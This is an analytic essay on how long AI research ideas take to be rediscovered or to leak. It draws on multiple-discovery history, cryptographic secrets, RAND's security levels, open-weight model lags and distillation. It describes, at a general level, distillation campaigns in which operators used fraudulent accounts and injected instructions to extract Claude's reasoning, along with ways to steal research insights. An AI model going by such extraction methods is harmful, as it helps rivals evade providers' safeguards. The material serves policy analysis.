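The harm from publishing or leaking an idea depends largely on its rediscovery time, the expected wait until someone else would have found it independently. Fewer companies at the frontier should lengthen that wait, and AI agents that search faster should shorten it. A simple formula helps compare the two effects.

### A simple model

Suppose that n other groups are looking for an idea and that each finds it at an average rate of a times per year. If they search independently, their rates add up, and the expected rediscovery time in years is:

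1 ÷ (n × a)

The inputs in this table are invented:

| Situation | Groups (n) | Rate per group per year (a) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many groups, no automation | 50 | 0.1 | 2.4 months |
| Three groups, no automation | 3 | 0.1 | 40 months |
| Three groups, search twice as fast | 3 | 0.2 | 20 months |
| Three groups, search 10 times as fast | 3 | 1 | 4 months |
| Three groups, search 30 times as fast | 3 | 3 | 1.3 months |

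Going from 50 groups to three makes the combined search about 17 times slower, so the wait returns to its old length once automation makes each group about 17 times faster. This break-even point is the same for easy and hard ideas, because *a* cancels out.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, which is far short of a 17-fold speedup. If the search for any one idea also doubled in speed, the wait in the example would be 20 months. Even the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues think possible after full automation would leave the wait longer than it was with 50 groups. Chips may also limit the speedup. If a tenth of the time it takes to find an idea is taken up by waiting for experiments that agents can't speed up, the search can never be more than ten times as fast, however many agents a company runs.

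But counting companies probably exaggerates how much searching the world loses, because researchers who leave small groups for a leading company keep looking for ideas. If each of the three companies already searches as much as ten of the old groups did, automation needs to speed up their searching by only about 1.7 times for the world to search as much as before. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) treats a scientific genius as equivalent to many less talented scientists, and the same reasoning applies to a company with 30,000 agents.

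An expected wait is also only an average. If it is 40 months, there is an even chance that someone finds the idea within 28 months, but about a 5 percent chance that nobody finds it within ten years. The formula assumes that the chance of success stays constant, but an idea may become easier to find as related work accumulates, or harder as people lose interest in the subject.

Even if someone else would soon have found the same idea, a lot of progress can happen before they do. If all AI research goes 30 times as fast, as much happens in 1.3 months as used to happen in 40. A company that learns of an idea from a leak could gain as large a technical lead as before, but would hold it for a much shorter time. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would lose much less if AI progress came 1.3 months early than if it came 40 months early.

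### When the searchers think alike

The formula also assumes that each group searches independently of the others. This is doubtful if the groups use AI models with similar designs and much the same training text. If three companies' agents try the same ideas in the same order, the companies effectively count as one group. In the example with search 30 times as fast, the expected wait then rises from 1.3 months to 4.

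Shared blind spots could matter more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agents can find nine ideas in ten and that only people can find the tenth, at the old rate of 0.1 per group per year. The wait is 1.3 months for the ideas agents can find and 40 months for the ones they miss. The average is about five months, and more than three quarters of it comes from the missed ideas. The wait for those would be even longer if people had stopped looking because agents had taken over the search.

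There is good evidence that AI tools lead people to the same discoveries in computer security. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who uses AI to find a flaw in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to treat the flaw as already public. In the security team's experience, several researchers routinely report the same flaw at once, often on the same day. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

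This has upset the long-standing custom of telling a software's maintainers about a security flaw in private and giving them time, often 90 days, to fix it before anyone else hears of it. The custom was reasonable when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. In one recent case, a second researcher independently reported a serious Linux flaw nine hours after the first.

Flaws in public code are an extreme case of parallel discovery, because everyone can read the code, many people use the same tools, and a working demonstration quickly confirms a flaw. A better way to train a model may take weeks to test and may depend on details that only one company knows. Companies also use their own models for research, although different models can still make parallel discoveries, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate findings in cryptography suggest. Within one company, agents working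 in parallel may narrow their search to a few ideas, so adding more agents may not widen the search much.

If one company's agents found an idea, a rival's similar agents will probably find it soon, so a leak changes little. But this similarity makes it more important to keep an idea private if an outside researcher had it and the company's agents had already missed it, because rivals' agents have probably missed it too.

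A researcher who is unsure which kind of idea they have could give several public models the problem without the solution and see whether any of them proposes the idea. If one does, withholding the idea would probably achieve little, though the researcher would have to trust that the question didn't give it away. If none does, the result is harder to interpret, because the companies' internal models are better than the public ones.

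### How often people find the same thing

Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1922 paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

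In 1961 Merton went further with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. Henry Cavendish, for example, died leaving many results that nobody knew of, and other scientists later rediscovered them. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes a similar case for technology. Edison's contribution to the light bulb was a bamboo filament that worked better than the one in an existing bulb, and Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray.

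In his 1963 paper, Merton pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. They have therefore rarely known n in the formula, and nobody knows how many scientists a problem needs. He warned that if funders save money by supporting only one or two groups, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some time. A long list of shared discoveries from a period with many searchers is therefore poor evidence about a period with three.

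A list of examples also can't show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that start from all the ideas in a field and count how many were discovered more than once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened with their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

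A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found a similar rate. Biologists usually deposit a structure in a shared database before they publish it, so the researchers could see when two teams had independently worked on the same protein or a close relative. This happened with 2.9 percent of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6 percent of lasting new technical terms first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks that figure is too high, because the same author may have written several of the papers, and puts the rate for scientific discoveries at roughly 2 to 3 percent.

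Patents give lower figures. Until 2013, the American patent office held a contest when two applicants claimed the same invention, and these contests affected only about 0.02 percent of successful applications. Clancy also estimates that at most about 8 percent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. He starts with the share of patents that examiners cited when rejecting a later application as not new, then lowers it because some applicants could narrow their claims. He puts little weight on the result because some of the rejected applicants may have copied the earlier invention.

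If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent per year, the formula gives an expected wait of 33 to 50 years. Clancy calculates that if the original discoverer gave up, there would be a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else had published the idea 20 years later. By this measure, the table's assumption of 50 groups is far too optimistic, because their combined rate of five finds per year is about 200 times as high.

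### Which ideas attract other searchers

Those rates are for typical ideas, most of which matter very little. Important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and biologists could largely predict which proteins would attract citations. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, which would leave a 12 percent chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years.

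In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one inventor or team had worked on the invention or at least described a plausible way to build it, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The rate hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Potter attributes multiple invention partly to many people noticing new possibilities at once. For instance, once inventors understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to send messages.

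However, an invention with several inventors may still have a long rediscovery time. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently built jet engines that both first ran in 1937. Potter also counts the transistor as having several inventors, because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed for its own. Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials available then. A working transistor in 1926 would have mattered a great deal, even though someone else would have invented it eventually.

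Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those that seem important only in hindsight, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried, because the list of 190 includes inventions of that kind and has a high rate of multiple invention overall. But he didn't calculate the rate for those inventions separately, and no list can include ideas that everyone missed.

A safety researcher who speeds up AI by accident has usually found something useful while looking for something else. AI companies may have thousands of agents looking for cheaper training methods but none studying the question that led the researcher to one. Lemley finds that nearly all significant technologies had near-simultaneous inventors, but that the exceptions often came from accidents or errors. For an accidental find, n may therefore be much smaller than the number of groups trying to build more powerful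 AI. Someone could still reach the idea by a more direct route, and the wait would then depend on how many such routes exist.

Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, suggests that simultaneous proofs often follow an "unlocking idea". For example, at least three independent proofs of one result in algebra appeared around 2003, all relying on a long classification theorem from 1987. Simultaneous proofs are less likely when only a few specialists can use the methods required. Whitty describes a difficult proof from 1998 that used such methods, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have produced one at the same time.

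A paper that gives everyone a missing piece is an unlocking idea, and many people will probably make the discoveries that follow from it independently. An idea that can't be found without a giant training run or an unreleased model is closer to the proof from 1998. Only a few companies have the equipment, so n is small even if thousands of researchers elsewhere are clever enough.

### Why low rates don't make ideas irreplaceable

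Researchers usually stop looking for something once they learn that someone else has found it. A scientist gets little credit for coming second, and an inventor can't patent what someone else has already patented. Suppose six teams are within a year of the same result and one of them publishes. The other five turn to new problems, and people later credit the discovery to one team, even though another would have made it within a year.

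The measured rates therefore cover only the period before publication, and the expected wait before a rival finds the same idea depends on how long that period is. If 2.5 percent of projects are beaten to publication and a project takes a year, the expected wait is about 40 years. At the same rate, it is about 40 months if a project takes a month, as it might when researchers post their results online at once, and about 40 days if agents finish a project in a day. Clancy's figures come mostly from slow fields, so they don't show that a typical idea in AI would take decades to find again.

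A change in American patent law gives direct evidence that publication reduces duplicated work, though the effect looks modest. When the patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent. Patents are hard to search, so many inventors may not have noticed the earlier application even after the change. AI researchers have agents that can read every new paper, so they probably stop duplicating each other's work much sooner.

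Better evidence comes from periods when scientists couldn't read each other's work. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. If most ideas had been inevitable, both sides might have gone on finding the same things.

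During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialties. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy notes that it is far from clear whether ending the two sides' isolation from each other greatly improved mathematics as a whole. The most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or both sides may have found them independently.

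So publication explains some of the low rates but probably not all of them. Isolation also affects the formula in two ways, because companies that keep their methods secret may drift into different lines of research, as the wartime scientists did. Their searches would then be more independent, but fewer companies would be looking for any particular idea.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

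In a forum discussion, one researcher asked for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The researcher suggested Claude Shannon's theory of information, because the closest earlier work was 20 years old and nobody seemed to have made much progress since. Another candidate was penicillin, since people had noticed that mold could kill bacteria about 30 years before anyone investigated it as a medicine. Other participants proposed Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the idea that the Earth is a sphere, which Chinese scholars apparently didn't reach independently in more than two thousand years.

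It is very difficult to prove that no one else would soon have made a given discovery. One commenter pointed out that Shannon's and Einstein's rivals may have been close behind and never had a chance to publish. Even if everyone in a small field swore that they had been nowhere near the discovery, they might have said so to be gracious, or their students might have found it a year later. A participant who asked two chatbots for more examples of such discoveries had to delete several, including general relativity, after recognizing that they had more than one discoverer.

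Some of the remaining candidates also look weaker on inspection. Edward Lorenz came across mathematical chaos in 1961 while running computer simulations. Far more people were running such simulations within a decade or two, so someone else would probably have noticed it. By their own account, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA only months, or perhaps a year, ahead of their competitors.

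Social scientists have also had long and sometimes fierce debates about what counts as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge, because two people can reach one idea by different routes and describe it in different words. Participants on the forum had a similar argument about Richard Feynman's way of doing quantum mechanics. One thought it added little because it was mathematically equivalent to other physicists' work, and another replied that it was far simpler to use. For accidental acceleration, an alternative counts as the same discovery in practice if it would have had the same effect. A rival's method that saves as much computing power can replace the leaked one even if it works quite differently.

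The opposite mistake is to count a copy as an independent discovery. Charles Goodyear spent years developing vulcanized rubber when, according to one forum participant, nobody else was looking in that direction. Thomas Hancock also developed a process, but Potter found that he apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. AI companies that study each other's products could produce many copies that look like independent discoveries.

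The best evidence that a discovery was far ahead of its time comes from cases where others kept searching without knowing of it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his lensmaking methods secret, and other makers took decades to match his microscopes. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance, but almost nobody noticed until several scientists rediscovered them more than 30 years later.

Mendel's case also shows that a long rediscovery time doesn't guarantee a large effect. Biologists recognized his work only around the time they would have found the laws anyway, so his being decades ahead changed little. A brilliant idea in an obscure safety paper could have equally little effect, although such a paper is less likely to be overlooked now that AI agents can read every paper.

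### What AI companies' records could show

AI companies could measure rediscovery far better than historians can, because they keep dated records of both successes and failures. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could list the important techniques each one uses, note when each company first proposed and tested them, and match the lists.

Suppose the evaluator finds 20 techniques that one company had first and kept secret, and two other companies that each searched for all of them. If each of the two searched for an average of half a year per technique before finding it or reaching the end of the study, they spent a total of 20 company-years searching. If they made ten rediscoveries, a is about 0.5 per year, and with two searchers the expected wait is a year. The evaluator would have to include the techniques that nobody found again, or the wait would look too short. The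 evaluator would also have to leave out those that a rival learned from a former employee, a publication or a product.

To establish n, the evaluator would need to know which companies were looking for a technique and had enough chips to test it. Logs of failed experiments would help, since they record the unsuccessful searchers whom Merton found missing from the history of science. Comparing results from 2024 with results from 2026 would show how much automation has raised a, particularly if the records indicate whether a person or an agent proposed each idea.

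Safety researchers would learn most from a study of their own field. An evaluator could collect techniques that companies adopted from safety papers and check whether anyone at those companies, human or AI, had already proposed them. If most of the techniques were already in the companies' records, the papers made little difference. If the companies had run thousands of agents on the same problems without finding the techniques, they probably got them much sooner because of the papers.

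To measure how alike the models are, an evaluator could choose 100 techniques that are missing from the models' training data, give models from three companies the problems that these techniques solve, and record which techniques each model finds. Suppose each finds 20. If their successes were independent, the three together would find about 49. If all three found the same 20, the second and third models would add no new discoveries.

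Even very different models would overlap somewhat, because some problems are easier than others. The evaluator could therefore give the same problems to teams of human researchers and see whether the models overlap more than the people do. It could then publish the waiting times and the amount of overlap without naming any techniques.

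## How long important ideas stay secret

A rival can steal an idea, hire someone who knows it, or work it out from a finished product, so a secret can leak long before anyone finds the idea independently. Suppose a rival would take 40 months on average to find an idea alone, but only four months on average to get it through a leak. If the monthly chance of each stays constant, the rival has the idea after about 3.6 months on average. If better security raises the average wait for a leak to 24 months, the rival has the idea after 15 months on average. Accidentally publishing the idea would therefore save the rival about four times as much time under the better security.

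### Secrets in cryptography

Cryptography provides some of the best evidence on how long secrets last, because people who kept them have since published the dates. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought it obvious that two people needed to share a secret before they could exchange secure messages, so nobody had a reason to look for a way around this.

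Ellis changed his mind after reading about a wartime idea for protecting telephone calls. The listener adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracts it to recover the speech. An eavesdropper can't do the same because only the listener knows the noise. The two people don't need to share a key because the listener helps hide the message. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work similarly, and within minutes he had a proof that it could in principle.

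He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970, but left the search for a practical method to better mathematicians. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found one that depends on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied together. Malcolm Williamson later devised a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. Academic researchers who knew nothing of this work then published all three ideas. The table gives the dates, along with those for differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that IBM kept secret.

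| Idea | Written up or known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on multiplying two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key while others listen | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

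Williamson wrote up his idea long after he had it, so GCHQ's real lead was longer than three months. Diffie, one of the academic inventors, accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ did not officially disclose the work until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile. It kept its secret for 27 years, but the main ideas were public for the last 20.

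Secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ's own progress. Its mathematicians took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method, while academics took ten months to get from the first public paper on the idea to nearly the same method. The academics also invented another family of schemes that nobody at GCHQ had thought of, although those turned out to be weak. This is only one comparison, but it makes sense that an idea develops faster when more people can work on it. An AI company that limits an idea to a small team may slow its own progress in the same way.

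IBM's secret lasted much longer. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that he and the rest of the team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way to find a secret key. The attacker has a machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows how that difference changes at each step. Because the machine combines both messages with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference. Some patterns of differences are more likely than others, and the attacker can use them to work out the key from a great many pairs of messages.

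The team designed DES to resist the method, so even the best version of the attack needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. The government published the whole algorithm, but after talks with the National Security Agency, IBM did not publish the reasons for the design, because they would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. The silence led many people to suspect that the design contained a deliberate weakness.

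Outsiders could study DES for more than a decade, and some worked out several of its design rules from the finished cipher. But they didn't find the method until the late 1980s, when several people came close at nearly the same time. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on the method that year, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. In the preface to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir credit another cipher, FEAL, with prompting the first version of their attack. Den Boer and Murphy were also attacking FEAL.

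The method was probably harder to discover by studying DES, which IBM had protected so well, than by studying FEAL, which was weaker. If so, the secret lasted 16 years partly because the many outsiders trying to break DES lacked an easy example. Similarly, an AI training technique that has an obvious effect only in very large models could stay secret until someone finds a small model in which it also works.

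But AI companies will probably find it harder to keep secrets for that long. Ellis points out that most scientists want to be the first to publish, while professional cryptographers work in closed communities because their discoveries are worth most when adversaries don't know them. AI researchers published almost everything until recently, and they often move between competing companies. The cases above are also famous partly because the secrets lasted, and ideas that leaked within a month would be much less memorable.

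### The graphite measurements

Secrecy can also stop a rival from noticing a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known example in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on advanced AI. To build a nuclear reactor, physicists needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many. In the fall of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements in the United States suggested that graphite would work. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret from Germany. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually agreed not to publish.

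In early 1941, Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water instead. If Fermi had published, German physicists would have had a reason to check Bothe's work.

Bothe looked for the answer only a few months after Fermi, so Fermi's silence would have gained very little if Bothe had measured correctly. A simple estimate of rediscovery time treats everyone who hasn't found an idea as still looking for it, so it leaves out those who get a wrong result and stop. An AI company might likewise test a good technique, get a bad result because of a bug, and give up. A published success would then save it far more than the few weeks the experiment takes, because it would otherwise never have tried again.

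It is hard to establish Aschenbrenner's claim that the mistake doomed the German bomb effort. Reactors can also run with heavy water, so the error made a German reactor harder to build but not impossible. Another measurement could have corrected Bothe's at any time. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed an enormous industrial effort to make a bomb, and it never mounted one. Fermi's silence probably slowed the German project, but we can't tell from this story by how many months or years.

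### How far ahead AI company employees are

AI companies haven't released comparable records, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has estimated how much their employees know that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, drafted in May 2026, he compares seeing the private information that employees of a leading AI company normally see with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months later, including industry rumors. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

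He considered three kinds of information. He thinks employees' most important advantage is knowing how their company trains models to behave well and what goes wrong in the process. They also learn early what new models can do, though companies now usually release models soon after finishing them. He thinks knowing about new algorithms has historically mattered least. As evidence that companies have few big secrets, he points out that open-weight models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. Employees he asked gave a similar median estimate.

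This is one informed guess, and Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of it. He was also judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not how long companies keep techniques from rivals. He might learn almost nothing about safety from a method that halves the cost of training, though it could be worth billions to a competitor. He is also better informed than most outsiders, because he talks to AI company staff all the time and some researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets.

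His examples include secrets that lasted longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. It also had an early version of its reasoning models by November 2023, but released the first of them, o1, ten months later. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1's announcement. R1 therefore arrived at least 14 months after OpenAI had the idea working, but most of that time passed before OpenAI announced o1. It is impossible to tell how much of DeepSeek's speed came from knowing that the approach worked, from its own earlier work, or from studying o1's answers.

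Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train models to reason this way. Employees who make that mistake can easily give away an important idea, because they see no reason to guard it. A safety researcher at a leading company might mention a training method as background in a paper, and rivals might learn more from that mention than from the paper's findings.

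Chinchilla scaling, the rule for balancing model size and training data, is a counterexample. It was one of the most valuable algorithmic insights of the period, yet people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of it before DeepMind published it. The two companies may not have discovered it independently of each other, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Still, DeepMind's paper mainly helped groups other than these two, which were among its strongest competitors.

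Shlegeris expects employees' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models quickly, but it might then grow much larger as AI speeds up research. A company that is confident of its lead could keep its best models for its own use, and employees might gossip less. If research moved ten times as fast as it does now, being 2.5 months behind would mean missing 25 months of progress at today's pace. An accidental disclosure could therefore become far more valuable to rivals at the time when companies are most determined to prevent one.

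### Why ideas are harder to protect than models

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) examines what it would take to prevent such disclosures, and compares protecting ideas with protecting a model's weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to get them.

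Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The central mechanism of the Transformer is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call. A stolen idea is also useful for longer than a stolen model, because a company can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. But the thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use it.

With help from 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. Most would also work for stealing model weights, but six are specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder, recruiting former employees and drawing people out in conversation. The experts worried most about people. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees.

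The study sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets, with up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal procedures for departing staff |
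| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal divisions between projects; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, with up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the outside; soundproof rooms; limits on travel and remote work; rules for reporting relationships |
| 5 | The most important operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site; nobody in two of the most sensitive projects |

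Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the top two security levels would restrict people's work and lives, but don't give a cost in dollars. At level 4, employees would need approval for what they publish and would go through checks when they left secure areas. At level 5, security would take priority even over urgent repairs to failed systems. Secure buildings and vetting could take years to prepare, and companies might need government help.

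These measures could also slow research directly. Many advances come from combining ideas, which is difficult when nobody is allowed to know about two sensitive projects at once. The experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary to protect against states and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether particular ideas justified that burden.

Aschenbrenner is more optimistic. He thinks only a few dozen people at a company need to know exactly how to implement a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He notes that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though, according to people he has spoken to, an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour. He thinks American companies should accept 10 percent slower research if this keeps rivals from stealing the results. However, one company has little reason to slow down alone,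 because its competitors would move ahead.

Automation could make secrets easier to keep, since fewer people would need to know them. But security staff at AI companies warned that coding assistants with access to a company's files may show employees information they aren't supposed to see. If thousands of agents can read everything, one careless question could reveal any project's secrets to someone outside it.

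For anyone worried about accidental speedups, the lower security levels look like the best value. Training employees and limiting who knows what would prevent many accidental leaks, such as someone saying too much at a conference, at little cost. The top levels would matter mainly if foreign agencies were already trying to steal the same ideas.

### A forecast from 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic secrets would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in algorithmic efficiency puts a company two years ahead of its rivals, and a hundredfold advantage puts it four years ahead. He expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could protect their secrets. He also expected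 open models to fall much further behind, because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

The gap is still far smaller than that. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but only by months. ChinaTalk estimates the gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow so closely. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a seven-month lead is roughly equivalent to having twice as much computing power, and a 14-month lead to having a little under four times as much.

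This is an imperfect test of the forecast. Aschenbrenner predicted a large gap only if companies greatly improved their security. Otherwise, he thought, China would have the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. A small gap could therefore mean that secrets are worth less than he thought, that they leaked as he feared, or that rivals found another way to catch up. The "few years" in his forecast also aren't over, and he expected some gains from better algorithms in addition to the steady trend.

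The harm from accidentally publishing a secret depends on why rivals have kept up. If secrets are worth little or have already leaked, publishing one does little additional harm. But if rivals have kept up without learning valuable secrets, an accidental disclosure could still help them a lot.

### What the lag of open-weight models measures

People often use open-weight models to judge how quickly ideas spread, because anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a public proprietary model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score on the same index to when the developer released the open-weight model's weights. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon Ergo was 175.

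Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current best open model, had its weights released on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 first reached the same level. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because the best open model falls another day behind every day until someone releases a better one. A lag measured on a release date therefore always looks shorter than the average.

Other methods give longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which promotes open models, and four months from Epoch AI. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can more easily prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private tests may better reflect how models perform on new problems.

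All these measures start when a company releases a proprietary model, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company had kept a model internal for seven months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a measured lag of three months would be an actual lag of ten.

### Why distillation makes the lag misleading

An open-weight model can also catch up through distillation, without its developer learning how the leading model was made. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and often its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

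Companies commonly distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it to them. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

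NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) goes further. It calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and says it significantly shortens their development time. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro may owe its position partly to distillation. Anonymous sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* said Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train the model. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

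American companies have commercial reasons to attribute their rivals' success to copying, and the US government has political ones. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the focus on distillation overlooks the market for training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments. Companies close behind them, often in China, later buy the same environments at a steep discount, and their models catch up partly because of this better training material.

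Shlegeris acknowledges in a footnote that distillation weakens his argument from open-weight models, because it raises their scores and makes their developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. But the lag can also make ideas seem to spread more slowly than they do. A Chinese company might learn of a new training method within weeks but wait months for enough chips to use it, which would delay its next model.

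A small lag is therefore a poor reason to think that publishing a method does no harm. Suppose a developer has used distillation to get within three months of the leader but is two years behind in its methods. It can stay that close only while it has access to the leader's answers. If someone publishes the missing methods, it can start improving its models independently and may even overtake the leader.

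Access to a leading model can speed up a rival's research by providing skilled help, too. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training systems and to study model designs and training environments. If so, Claude helped Alibaba's research even if it revealed none of Anthropic's secrets. As models get better at AI research, companies that sell access to them may speed up their rivals more through this help than by accidentally revealing ideas.

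Recent attempts to block distillation could show how much open-weight models' lag depends on it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. People familiar with the Chinese companies' efforts say the companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defenses were weaker. If OpenAI closes that route too and open-weight models fall well behind, distillation was probably making up for ideas their developers didn't have. If the lag hardly changes, the developers probably know most of the leaders' methods already, or can buy enough good training material to manage without them.

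## Whether a single advance compounds when AI improves AI

An idea that reaches AI companies early could do more harm than its size suggests if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Suppose someone publishes a method that makes research agents 10 percent more efficient. A company can then run 10 percent more of them on the same chips, the extra agents find further improvements, and those improvements make room for more agents. In the standard models of this feedback loop, however, a one-off gain brings every later advance forward by the same number of days, so the time saved does not grow.

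### How the loop works

Better software gives a company more AI labor, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers compare these two effects using the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

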